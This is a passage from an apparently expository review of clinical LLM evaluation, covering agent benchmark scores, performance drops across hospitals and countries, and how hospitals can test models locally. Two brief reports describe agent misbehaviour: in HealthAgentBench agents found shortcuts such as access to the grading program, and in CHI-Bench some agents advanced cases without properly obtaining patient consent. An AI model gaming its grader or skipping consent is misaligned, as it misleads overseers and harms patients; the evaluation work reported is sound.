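Two experienced physicians missed the diagnosis in about half of the triage cases, which shows why a comparator is so important. Rao and colleagues had no clinicians answer their questions, so the 80% failure rate on differential diagnosis doesn't show whether the models were worse than a hospital's own staff. They acknowledge that their study was not designed for that comparison.

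The planned use determines which result is more relevant. If a doctor will read the list as a second opinion, the Boston scoring measures something close to what matters, because a doctor can cross out an unlikely suggestion in seconds. If software will order a test for every condition on the list, wrong additions cost money and can harm patients, so a stricter scoring rule makes more sense. Neither study measured what doctors do after they see the model's answer, but the randomized trials covered later address that question.

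Skill at differential diagnosis is also weak evidence of skill at other clinical decisions, so a hospital that wants help with triage should not rely on a study of diagnosis. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested how well seven models judged the urgency of patients' needs, using 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki. The best two, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the same urgency level as the hospital's doctors for 61.7% of patients. Their weighted kappa was about 0.47. This statistic measures agreement beyond chance, with large disagreements counted more heavily, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Doctors don't always agree on urgency either, so some of these disagreements may not be errors by the model.

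### Lookups and orders in a record system

*MedAgentBench*, the source of the potassium example earlier, tests whether an agent can find the right entries and write valid orders in a simulated record system. Half of its 300 tasks are lookups, such as finding a patient's latest magnesium level or average blood glucose. The other half require an action, such as recording a blood pressure or ordering a referral. The records come from 100 Stanford patients and hold about 785,000 entries.

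Jiang and colleagues gave the agent only one attempt at each task because a single wrong order can harm a patient. The agent has at most eight steps, and in each it can send a search, send an order or finish. For lookups, a program compares the agent's answer with a reference solution. For actions, the program checks the contents of the order against hand-written rules.

| Model | All tasks | Lookups | Actions |
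|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 69.7% | 85.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 72.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.0% | 52.7% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.3% | 38.7% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.3% | 50.0% | 42.7% |

These are some of the original scores, published in 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score of the 12 models but came fifth on actions, where it failed 69 of 150 tasks. A hospital choosing an agent to prepare orders by overall score would have picked the wrong model. Set-up may also have affected the scores. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 18.0% overall, far below the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trouble with the required output format is a more likely reason than a loss of medical ability.

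Scores are now much higher. *Cura 1T* (2026), which presents a model trained for healthcare work, reports 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 89.4% for GPT-5.5, neither of which had special training for the benchmark. The paper's own model reached 94.0%, or about one more task in every 300 than Claude Opus 4.8. A version trained for this benchmark alone reached 97.3%, but the developers accepted a lower score to preserve the model's performance on other tests.

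The old and new scores are not directly comparable. Jiang and colleagues never carried out the agent's orders in their simulated system. Their program checked that each order was readable, told the agent that the order had succeeded, and graded its contents afterwards. In *Cura 1T*, each model used its built-in method for calling tools, and the system could reject a faulty order. One of the gains the paper reports also came partly from fixing a test configuration error that had altered the prompt.

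The set-up may account for much of the rise in scores since 2025. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for LLMs, cites a follow-up paper on the benchmark in which GPT-4.1 succeeded on 91.0% of tasks without memory of earlier cases. This was within three percentage points of the score of a much newer Claude model. Adding a memory raised GPT-4.1's score further, as a later section describes.

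The remaining errors matter for a hospital with its own record system. Before its extra training, the *Cura 1T* model often identified the right clinical action but sent an order with a missing field or a wrong code, and the system rejected it. The benchmark supplies the local codes with each task, as in the potassium example, so even a score of 94% depends on someone writing them down correctly and keeping them up to date.

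### From admission to discharge

Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built *ClinicalMC* to test models on whole hospital stays, with 5,804 cases in English and 1,275 in Chinese. The model picks a department, requests tests, makes a preliminary diagnosis and plans treatment. It then reassesses the patient and adjusts the plan as new information arrives, before giving a final diagnosis. The English cases average about five rounds of reassessment.

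At each step of the main experiment, the model received the correct answers to all earlier steps, so its mistakes could not build up. The table shows English results for the model with the highest average, a newer commercial model, and a medical student who answered 100 sampled cases.

| Task and measure | Mixtral 8x22B | GPT-5-mini | Medical student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right department (accuracy) | 59.8% | 61.7% | 90.0% |
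| Tests on admission (recall) | 42.6% | 28.2% | 86.4% |
| Preliminary diagnosis (F1) | 27.7% | 31.9% | 88.8% |
| First treatment plan (overlap) | 10.9% | 13.2% | 83.1% |
| Later treatment plans (overlap) | 6.3% | 4.7% | 92.1% |
| Final diagnosis (F1) | 87.8% | 58.5% | 91.0% |
| Average of all 11 measures | 49.8% | 46.9% | 87.5% |

Performance on final diagnosis again looks much better than on the earlier steps, but by then the model has read the correct assessment from every previous round, so some of the work is summarising. Performance on treatment plans falls after the first one. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the growing record, in which old and repeated tests make the patient's current state harder to see. Their explanation fits Rodman's doubt about patients who have spent a month in hospital.

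The very low treatment scores measure overlap, which is the number of treatments that appear in both plans divided by the number that appear in either. If the reference plan has two treatments and the model lists both along with eight others, the overlap is only 20%, even though some of those eight may be harmless or even sensible. Hou and colleagues read 200 wrong answers and identified unnecessary tests and treatments as one type of error, so the low scores do reflect a real fault, but they don't measure how often a plan was dangerous.

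The human score is just as difficult to interpret. One medical student matched the later treatment plans 92% of the time, across cases from 24 departments. This surprisingly high score suggests that the student understood what kind of answer would count as correct, which the models may not have done. Two models trained on the source of the English cases chose the right department in only 0.02% of them. Random guessing among 24 departments would be right about 4% of the time, so these models were probably failing to produce usable answers. The paper instead cites the result as evidence that the benchmark requires difficult reasoning.

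The choice of patients also limits the benchmark. The English cases come from published case reports, which tend to describe unusual patients, and *ClinicalMC* excludes patients who died or did not improve. A hospital would most want to know how a model handles patients who are getting worse. *ClinicalMC* also tested none of the leading models of 2026, so it is better evidence of which steps are difficult than of how well a current product would perform them.

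### Harder tests for agents

Newer agent benchmarks do include the latest models. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) tested six of them on 75 healthcare tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43 | 57.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38 | 50.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38 | 50.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 31 | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 32.0% |

The best model failed on more than two tasks in five. With only 75 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around its score runs from 46% to 68%, so its lead of five tasks could be due to chance. The gap between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is much larger, at 19 tasks, which shows how quickly a published score can become outdated. When models' scores are only a few tasks apart, cost may be the deciding factor. Running all 75 tasks once cost about $354 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $136 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, or roughly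 $4.70 and $1.80 per task.

*HealthAgentBench* tested each task with several agents before admitting it. A task was sent back for redesign if an agent found an unintended shortcut, such as access to the grading program, or if more than one answer was reasonable. These checks make the program less likely to mark correct answers wrong, as happens in several older tests. The low scores are therefore more likely to reflect real failures, and they are consistent with the 46% that Liu and colleagues reported for the best model on *PhysicianBench*. An agent that scores over 90% on the short tasks of *MedAgentBench* can still fail about half the time on longer tasks.

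Repeating a task gives another measure of reliability. *CHI-Bench* (2026) tests agents on administrative work such as prior authorization, in which an insurer decides whether to pay for a treatment before the patient receives it. Agents had to follow a handbook of 1,290 documents. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the Claude Code program, completed 28.0% of tasks on a single attempt, and no agent completed more than 20% of tasks on all three attempts. A hospital that tests an agent only once on each sample case can therefore overestimate its reliability.

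The score also depended on which model graded the runs. A Claude model graded them originally, and when the researchers regraded the best agent with GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, the agent's score fell from 28.0% to 21.8%. In the care management tasks, some agents moved a case forward without properly obtaining the patient's consent, an error that a check of task completion alone would have missed.

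## Performance in other hospitals and populations

The tests described so far gave models new tasks. A model can also do the same task at a new hospital, with different patients and records. The best evidence on how this change affects performance comes from studies that tested one model on the same task in at least two places and reported a score for each.

Only some of this research is about decision support, in which a model advises a clinician about a patient, for example by predicting whether the patient will return to hospital, classifying a brain scan or suggesting a treatment. The rest covers related tasks such as assigning diagnosis codes, extracting facts from notes and sorting online enquiries. Those results are useful because the tasks also require a model to read local text, but a 10-point drop in coding accuracy doesn't mean that a diagnostic tool would also lose 10 points.

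### Moves between hospitals

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, tested ClinicLLM, which uses a patient's admission note to predict readmission within 30 days of discharge. This is decision support, but the model is now mainly of historical interest because it has 109 million parameters, while even small current LLMs have billions, and it returns a probability instead of text. It was first trained on 7.2 million notes from one New York health system, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on 161,773 admission notes from the system's four hospitals.

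The table shows the AUC (area under the curve) and calibration error for new patients from the six months after the training period, with the shared model and with a version fine-tuned only on each hospital's own notes. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who came back than to one who did not. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual risk.

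| Hospital | Training notes | AUC, shared model | AUC, local version | Calibration error, shared model | Calibration error, local version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 74.6% | 74.0% | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 73.0% | 73.2% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 69.9% | 71.6% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 51.2% | 57.2% | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The shared model did barely better than chance at Hospital 4, even though its training data included that hospital's notes. A vendor's claim that a model was trained on data from several hospitals is therefore weak evidence that it works in each of them. Rahman and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the small number of notes from Hospitals 3 and 4. But when they trained the model on equal numbers of notes from Hospitals 1 and 2, it still did better at Hospital 1, so the amount of data can't fully explain the differences between hospitals.

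The AUC at Hospital 4 also depended on which patients the researchers tested. It was 70.9% on a random sample of notes from the training years, almost 20 points higher than on the later patients. Something may have changed at the hospital in 2021. The earlier score may also have been too high, because a random sample can include new notes about patients whose older notes the model had seen.

Chance could also have contributed to Hospital 4's low AUC. The hospital supplied about 2% of the training notes. If it supplied the same share of the roughly 20,600 later notes, its AUC is based on about 440 notes and 60 readmissions, and could be off by about 8 points in either direction. Even 8 points higher, it would still be well below 70.9%.

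Fine-tuning on local notes helped most where the shared model performed worst, but an AUC of 57.2% is still too low for clinical use. In NYU Langone's *Creating Foundational AI Models for the Health System*, neurosurgeon Eric Oermann, one of the paper's authors, gives a more optimistic account of a related model. He says its performance dropped between a Manhattan hospital and a Brooklyn one, but local fine-tuning "salvaged" the drop.

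Rahman and colleagues also tried training the models for Hospitals 3 and 4 on more than 100,000 similar notes from the whole system. This raised the AUC by about 4 points at both hospitals on notes from the training years. On later patients, it lowered the AUC by 2 points at Hospital 3 and 1 point at Hospital 4, so testing only on the older notes would have made the change look beneficial.

A Taiwanese study allows a cleaner comparison of the effects of time and place, although its task, diagnosis coding, is related to decision support but not the same. In *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BioMistral, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on about 100,000 discharge summaries from a university hospital in Kaohsiung. They later ran it on 10,688 summaries from live use in the same hospital and, without retraining,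 on older summaries from a hospital in Taitung. The table gives F1 scores.

| Version of BioMistral | Kaohsiung, original test (2019–2021) | Kaohsiung, live records (2024) | Taitung (2021–2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the discharge diagnosis | 0.780 | 0.754 | 0.620 |
| Same, with near-duplicates removed from training | 0.786 | 0.764 | 0.626 |
| Reads all sections of the summary | 0.798 | 0.779 | 0.636 |

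The model's score fell by 2 or 3 points over more than three years in the same hospital, and by another 13 to 14 points in the move to Taitung. The middle version's recall fell from 74% on the live records to 59% in Taitung, so it went from missing about one code in four to about two in five.

Dai and colleagues point to differences in documentation. More than half of the Kaohsiung summaries contained all five main sections, while those from Taitung often lacked operation notes and pathology reports. But missing sections can't explain the drop in the first two versions, which used only the discharge diagnosis, a section present in every summary from both hospitals. Rare codes don't explain it either, because the middle version's score still fell from 0.894 to 0.754 on the 50 most common codes alone. The remaining possible explanations are how doctors phrase diagnoses, the mix of illnesses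 (which differed considerably between the hospitals) and the habits of the local coders whose codes were used as the correct answers.

The paper describes the model's performance as stable across the two hospitals, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 14 points. The description is relative to older kinds of model, some of which did far worse. The score of a standard BERT model, an earlier type of language model that reads text but doesn't write it, fell from 0.421 on the live records to 0.115 in Taitung. But PLM-ICD, a BERT model built for coding, lost only 10.5 points between the original test and Taitung, compared with 16 for the basic version of BioMistral. BioMistral still scored higher in Taitung, so it was the better choice there.

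The live records came from a 13-week trial in which ten professional coders in Kaohsiung worked faster with AI suggestions. They saved the most time with PubMedGPT-2, whose F1 on the live records was only 0.528, so faster work is poor evidence that the suggestions are right. The trial did not include Taitung, where coders would have had more missing codes to find.

Two models that interpret brain scans, a task closer to diagnosis, also performed worse outside the collections used to build them. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, two of which fine-tuned language models that can also read images. One model classified patients as having Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or neither. It was right for 94% of patients in the collection used to build it, and for 86% and 89% in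 two others. The other model estimated patients' scores on a short test of memory and thinking. Its estimates explained 90% of the variation in scores in the original collection but only 25% in another.

The first of these drops may be overestimated. According to the review, the developers chose the best version of their model based on its results on the original test set. This tends to inflate the starting score of 94%, and therefore the apparent drop.

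### Differences between patient groups

A model can also do well on average in a hospital but badly for some of the patients there. Rahman and colleagues grouped the later patients in the ClinicLLM study by age, insurance, race and the number and severity of their other illnesses. The table shows the shared model's results for some of these groups.

| Patient group | Training notes | Readmitted within 30 days | AUC | Calibration error |
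|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 35 | 16,707 | 8.5% | 80.8% | 0.26 |
| Over 60 | 79,858 | 20.0% | 64.8% | 0.22 |
| Private insurance | 105,328 | 11.2% | 76.4% | 0.22 |
| Government insurance | 54,705 | 20.3% | 65.2% | 0.22 |
| Fewest other illnesses | 110,258 | 9.4% | 74.8% | 0.25 |
| Most severe other illnesses | 4,525 | 33.0% | 58.1% | 0.19 |
| White | 89,273 | 14.4% | 72.7% | 0.22 |
| Black | 19,207 | 15.8% | 71.7% | 0.21 |

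Patients over 60 supplied about half of the training notes, so a shortage of data can't explain the model's poor result for them. Part of the explanation is probably statistical. The AUC across all patients includes easy comparisons, such as an 80-year-old with heart failure against a healthy 25-year-old. Among patients over 60 these comparisons disappear, and the AUC falls even if each patient's predicted risk is as accurate as before. Calibration was slightly better in the sickest group than in the healthiest, which supports this explanation.

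The lower AUC still matters in practice. On a ward for older patients, the model has to make the hard comparisons, so its AUC there should be near 65%, whatever its AUC across the whole hospital.

The insurance results are harder to interpret because government insurance includes both Medicaid, for people with low incomes, and Medicare, mainly for people over 65, so the gap may reflect age as much as income. Rahman and colleagues also list Black patients among the groups for whom the model generalizes less well, but the AUC for Black patients was only 1 point below that for white patients. The most extreme AUCs were 81.3% for American Indian or Alaska Native patients and 57.8% for Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients. These groups supplied only 1,068 and 704 training notes, respectively, so neither figure is good evidence of how well the model performs for them.

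### Moves between online services

Rahman, Dai and their colleagues trained their models on local records. General LLMs don't depend on such training, but their performance can also vary between settings, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*. They studied a Chinese hospital's online consultation service, where software has to sort each patient's message into one of eight types, such as a question about a new symptom, a request to explain a test result or a prescription renewal. This is front-desk work, which is related to decision support but not the same task.

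The researchers labelled 4,814 messages and used them to train and test MacBERT, a Chinese language model with 100 million parameters. They also gave the task to two models with 7 billion parameters, the general Qwen2.5-7B and the medical HuatuoGPT-II, without examples or task-specific training. All three then sorted 497 messages from Haodf, a consultation platform that serves patients across China. The scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for the eight types and gives common types more weight.

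MacBERT's score fell 9.8 points, from 0.680 to 0.582. Scores for Qwen2.5-7B and HuatuoGPT-II fell about twice as much, from 0.585 to 0.389 and from 0.595 to 0.390. The paper's abstract reports 0.190 for HuatuoGPT-II on Haodf, but this looks like a misprint, because the confidence interval in the results runs from 0.349 to 0.431.

Neither of the larger models was trained on data from the first hospital, so their drop in performance must come from the messages or the labels. Haodf attracts more people who are asking about a problem for the first time and fewer who are managing a chronic disease, so it probably receives fewer requests to renew prescriptions. These were easy to recognise at the first hospital, where MacBERT found 169 of 180. The eight message types also came from a computer analysis of the first hospital's messages and may describe Haodf's less well.

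MacBERT's score fell less under the same change, so some of what it learned in training seems to have carried over. Xu and colleagues conclude that small trained models may be more useful than general LLMs for this kind of sorting. Their test doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because the LLMs were small and received no examples of the eight types, which a hospital could easily add to the prompt. Still, a hospital can't assume that a general model will keep its score in a new setting just because nobody adapted it to the original one.

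### Moves between countries

Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, tested how well models transfer between American and Pakistani records, in both directions. The Pakistani records were 200 notes from a cancer hospital network, labelled by six clinical experts. In the main task, which was extraction rather than decision support, a model had to mark every phrase that names a medical problem, test or treatment.

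The researchers used four medical language models with between 107 and 354 million parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each on public American notes and another on about 120 of the Pakistani notes, then tested both versions on notes from both countries. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Trained and tested on American notes | Trained on American, tested on Pakistani | Trained and tested on Pakistani notes | Trained on Pakistani, tested on American |
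|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| BioMegatron | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

Every model trained on American notes scored 15 to 26 points lower on Pakistani notes. The losses were larger when models answered questions about the notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, BioBERT's answers overlapped with the reference answers by 0.95 on American notes and 0.38 on Pakistani ones. Training on Pakistani notes raised the overlap on those notes to 0.84.

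Hasheminasab and colleagues see these results as a sign of bias in models built on data from rich countries. But models trained on Pakistani notes also lost between 19 and 36 points on American ones (last column of the table), so the problem seems to be any mismatch between training and use, rather than something specific to Pakistani patients.

Some of the mismatch may come from differences in annotation rather than medical differences. Two teams of annotators rarely agree on where every phrase begins and ends, for example whether to include "severe" in "severe chest pain". A model trained on one team's annotations will score lower against the other's, even if it interprets the note correctly. This would also help explain how training on only about 120 notes could recover so much of the loss.

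The fifth model was GPT-3.5, which the researchers did not fine-tune. It scored 0.77 on the American notes and 0.91 on the Pakistani ones, and also did better in Pakistan on the question-answering task. Hasheminasab and colleagues suggest that its broad training helped it handle varied writing. This is encouraging for hospitals outside rich countries, because most LLMs on sale today are more like GPT-3.5 than the four small medical models.

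GPT-3.5's scores are probably not comparable with the other models'. In all four of its extraction tests, its recall equals its accuracy to four decimal places. This happens when recall is averaged over every word in the notes, including the many that belong to no medical phrase. The other models' figures don't show this pattern. Comparing GPT-3.5's two scores with each other is safer, although the notes may differ in how many easy words they contain.

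### Other languages and ways of writing

*“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) reports tests of six open models on French records at the University Hospital of Lausanne. The choice of models reflected constraints that many hospitals share. Privacy rules barred the researchers from sending patient data to outside services, and the hospital's hardware could not comfortably run models larger than 24 billion parameters.

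One test measured whether the models could find information in long French documents. The researchers hid two sentences, "The dinosaur is called Jackson" and "Jackson is purple", far apart in half of 500 discharge letters and asked each model for the dinosaur's colour. Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 of 99.8% and Mistral Small 99.7%.

The same models did badly on real clinical tasks. The best one scored 0.35 at finding the side effects of immune therapy in cancer patients' letters. At finding names, dates and other personal details, the best LLMs scored 0.34, compared with 0.94 for a much smaller model that the hospital had trained on about 3,000 of its own documents. Five of the six LLMs scored zero on names, while the sixth, Mistral Small, scored 0.84. The zeros probably reflect answers in the wrong format, because models that can track a detail through a discharge letter should be able to recognise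 a surname.

Three clinicians rated the diagnoses and treatment plans that the models proposed for ten neurology patients. No model received a "satisfied" rating on any criterion, and most ratings fell between "dissatisfied" and "neutral". This is one of the few tests of actual decision support on local records in a language other than English, but it can't show how much the language worsened the results, because the researchers did not test the models on matching English records or include a larger model. The dinosaur test suggests that the models could read French well enough, so their size and the difficulty of the cases are more likely causes of the low ratings.

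Adapting a model for medicine did not make it more reliable in the hospital's test, which compared Phi-4 with a medical version of it, Meditron3-Phi4. Clinicians found invented information in 10% of Phi-4's translations of discharge letters and in 55% of Meditron3-Phi4's. Meditron3-Phi4 had also lost the ability to write long answers because its developers had trained it on short ones.

In one study reviewed by Adiniaev and colleagues, raters scored English and Chinese answers from ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Kimi to 72 questions about mild cognitive impairment. The English answers were rated higher for clarity and specificity, and English answers about treatment were also rated higher for accuracy. However, a different group of five raters scored each language, so the differences may only mean that the raters of the Chinese answers were stricter.

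Adiniaev and colleagues also cite research in which changing the style of a message was enough to change a model's advice on how urgently someone needed care. This matters for any tool that patients write to directly, because patients usually don't use the medical vocabulary found in exam questions.

### Studies with little or no drop

Other studies found that a model performed about equally well in different places. The preprint *Hazard-aware adaptations bridge the generalization gap in large language models* tested an LLM on five versions of a task that involved extracting smoking history from patient notes. Smoking history helps decide who should be screened for lung cancer, but extracting it is not itself decision support. The notes came from more than 100 sites of Veterans Affairs (VA), the American health service for former members of the military, and from MIMIC-III, a public collection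 of records from a Boston hospital.

The researchers grouped the model's errors by "hazard", the feature of a note or task that had caused the error, and rewrote the prompt to address these errors. The adapted prompts transferred between institutions better than plain instructions did. Macro-F1, an average that weights every category equally, was 0.86 on VA notes and 0.85 on MIMIC-III.

The analysis of 2,955 notes separates two reasons why a model might make more errors in a new hospital. One is that text the model tends to misread is more common there. VA notes contained more templated text, which the record system inserts automatically and which a model can mistake for a statement about the patient. Suppose a model gets 10% of templated notes wrong and 2% of all others. Its overall error rate would be 2.8% in a hospital where a tenth of the notes are templated and 6.8% where six tenths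 are, even though its error rate on each kind of note is the same in both.

In other cases, the hazard was about equally common in both institutions, but the model handled it worse in the one that had not been used to adapt it. This happened when the task required the model to go against its usual behaviour. A hospital that uses a prompt developed elsewhere should expect these problems even if its records look similar to those of the original institution.

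The overall result is good, but an average across more than 100 sites could be high even if the system performed poorly at a few of them. If five sites in a hundred scored 0.50 and the rest 0.88, the average would still be 0.86. In the same study, the system identified 59% of veterans who later developed lung cancer as eligible for screening, compared with 8% for the VA's current tools. The value of this large difference depends on how many veterans the system would wrongly call eligible.

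Stronger contrary evidence comes from a 7-billion-parameter prediction model described in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. Its developers trained it on the records of 42,160 patients in one health system to predict death, intensive care admission and readmission, and to recommend treatment. Its average AUC was 84%, and it performed almost as well in three outside health systems.

The way the developers prepared the records may explain much of this stability. They built each case around one of a few imaging tests, such as a CT scan of the lungs' blood vessels, and arranged age, laboratory results, diagnoses and reports in a fixed structure. The fixed structure removes many differences between record systems before the records reach the model, and choosing cases by imaging test makes the patients more alike. In the developers' own tests, an unadapted model given unstructured records did much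 worse. Another hospital could hope for the same stability only if it prepared its records in the same way, and the evidence does not cover patients who never had one of these imaging tests.

Well-known commercial models have had less testing of this kind. *Generative artificial intelligence in lung cancer care*, a review, describes a study in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and three older models recommended follow-up from 148 reports of lung screening scans at three institutions. The review cites the study as a demonstration that the approach is feasible. Whatever the scores, it would be weak evidence that performance is stable across institutions, because each had only about 50 reports on average. If a model were right 80% of the time, its accuracy at two of them could differ by about 16 percentage points through chance alone, as much as the drop in Taiwan.

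### Comparing the drops

The table puts the main before-and-after results side by side. AUC and accuracy are on a scale from 0 to 1 here, like F1.

| Study | Task | Model | Move | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Readmission (decision support), AUC | ClinicLLM | Largest to smallest of four hospitals | 0.746 | 0.512 | −23.4 |
| Adiniaev and colleagues (review) | Diagnosis from brain scans (decision support), accuracy | Fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 | Original to outside collection | 0.94 | 0.86 | −8 |
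| Dai and colleagues | Diagnosis coding, F1 | BioMistral | Kaohsiung (live records) to Taitung | 0.764 | 0.626 | −13.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | Sorting enquiries, F1 | MacBERT, trained locally | One hospital to national platform | 0.680 | 0.582 | −9.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | Sorting enquiries, F1 | Qwen2.5-7B, not adapted | One hospital to national platform | 0.585 | 0.389 | −19.6 |
| Hasheminasab and colleagues | Extraction, F1 | BioMegatron | American to Pakistani notes | 0.866 | 0.711 | −15.5 |
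| Hasheminasab and colleagues | Extraction, F1 | GPT-3.5, not adapted | American to Pakistani notes | 0.767 | 0.910 | +14.3 |
| *Hazard-aware adaptations* | Smoking history, F1 | LLM with adapted prompts | MIMIC-III to VA notes | 0.85 | 0.86 | +1 |

An average of the last column would be meaningless because a 10-point loss in AUC is not equivalent to a 10-point loss in F1, and because the choice of baseline is partly arbitrary. The Taiwanese drop, for example, is 13.8 points measured from the live records and 16 points from the original test.

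Most rows also cover only one new setting, such as the Taitung hospital or the Haodf platform, and the drop could have been much smaller or larger in another. ClinicLLM's row compares the best and worst of four hospitals, but the loss between the two largest hospitals was under 2 points.

The choice of models also limits this evidence, because most are small or old and researchers trained several of them for a single task. None of the rows covers a leading 2026 model giving diagnostic or treatment advice in two hospitals. Such a model might handle unfamiliar wording better, as GPT-3.5 seemed to in Pakistan, but it would still need the local codes in its input, like the agent in the potassium example.

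Publication bias could skew the table in either direction. Researchers can more easily publish a surprising failure than a finding that a model worked as well in a new hospital as it had before, which would make drops in performance look more common than they are. Drops would look rarer than they are if vendors mainly publish successes and hospitals that abandon a disappointing product see little reason to write a paper about it.

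## Testing a model on local cases before use

A hospital considering a current model can't rely on these older results and has to run its own test. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) calls the shortage of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major knowledge gap in medical AI. Much of the testing can use records the hospital already holds, and none of it requires access to the model's weights.

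### Fixing the use, the version and the prompt

The team should begin by writing down who will use the model, for which patients, at what moment and for what decision. This description should be specific enough to test. For example, "List up to five diagnoses for an adult at triage, for the doctor who will see the patient next" establishes which notes the model may read and which mistakes matter, while "Support in the emergency department" does not.

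The team also needs to record the exact model version, the full prompt, any documents or tools used, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Without that record, nobody can repeat the test after the vendor updates the model. Published studies often omit these details. In the radiology analysis that Yost and colleagues cite, only 43.0% of studies gave the full prompts and only 17.2% gave the settings that control randomness.

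The team also needs cases for writing the prompt, and has to keep these apart from the test cases. Suppose a team tries ten prompts on the same 50 cases, and each prompt would be right 85% of the time in the long run. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 92% by luck. Real prompts tend to fail on the same cases, so luck raises the best score less than this. But a prompt that someone rewrites after every error will also start to fit the quirks of those 50 patients. A simple safeguard is to write the prompt using one month's cases and test it on later ones.

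### Drawing the cases

The safest sample is consecutive, meaning that it includes every eligible patient from a chosen date until the team has enough. Cases that a colleague picks from memory tend to be clear and complete. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly measured models on patients they selected, which gives little evidence of how they perform with a frightened walk-in patient who can only half describe the problem. Rare emergencies hardly appear in a consecutive sample, so a team can add a set of dangerous conditions. It should report the score on that set separately, because mixing the two sets changes the case mix and therefore the positive predictive value.

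Old records are quick to collect, and the team already knows how those patients fared. But the records also include what staff wrote after the point at which the model would run. A discharge summary, or an admission note edited after a scan, gives the model the answer it is being tested on. The team therefore has to remove everything staff saved after that point, checking the time each entry was saved and not just the date of the visit.

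Even a record cut off at the correct point contains traces of what clinicians suspected. Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, used a system that was not an LLM to predict deterioration in heart patients in intensive care. The AUC was 0.816 with the full set of data and 0.767 with only 29 columns that recorded how staff had documented and managed the patient, without vital signs or test results. Removing those columns from the full system lowered its AUC by only 0.007, so it did not depend on them. Still, a model can score well on old records partly by picking up staff suspicions, and it may do less well earlier in the visit, before staff suspect anything.

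### Deciding what counts as right

A later outcome makes a good reference when the model predicts something that the hospital will record anyway. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* compared predictions of children's length of stay, made on admission, with the actual length of stay in 1,052 admissions, so no panel had to judge the predictions. Outcomes work less well for assessing advice, since patients can recover despite poor treatment. And if doctors admitted a patient whom the model would have sent home, nobody can know how that patient would have done at home.

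When a model gives advice, the usual reference is a panel of clinicians, and one clinician is too few. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* had eight clinicians sort 30 written cases by cardiovascular risk. Their weighted kappa against the agreed standard ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. A hospital that used the lowest-scoring clinician as its only judge would have failed an excellent model. Two independent reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements, make this mistake much less likely.

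The easiest reference standard to obtain is what the treating doctor did, but comparing a model against it measures how closely the model imitates the doctor. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* tested commercial LLMs on 288 emergency visits. The models were about equally good at separating visits with a missed diagnosis from the rest, but they agreed with physicians at different rates because some flagged missed diagnoses more readily than others.

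Reviewers who read only the notes also can't examine the patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, a study at two Nigerian clinics, on-site physicians saw and treated the patients whose care plans they judged, without knowing whether an LLM had helped with each plan. The study also included laboratory tests for common conditions. Few hospitals could afford to do this for hundreds of patients, but doing it for a small sample would show whether reviewers miss something by reading only the notes.

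### Using an LLM as a grader

If an LLM grades free-text answers, clinicians don't have to read every one. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the usual process, in which clinicians first write a rubric (a list of criteria the answer must meet) and then people, an LLM or both apply it.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of LLMs used as graders in healthcare. In the studies that compared LLM graders with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot by task. Of the 54 studies on clinical decision support, only eight concerned treatment and five concerned clinical safety and quality, so there is the least evidence about the uses that carry the most risk for a hospital.

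Three studies show the range. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* covers answers to patients' questions about surgery, *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* covers answers to questions about eye problems, and *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* covers chatbot conversations with simulated users at risk of suicide. All figures in the table measure agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

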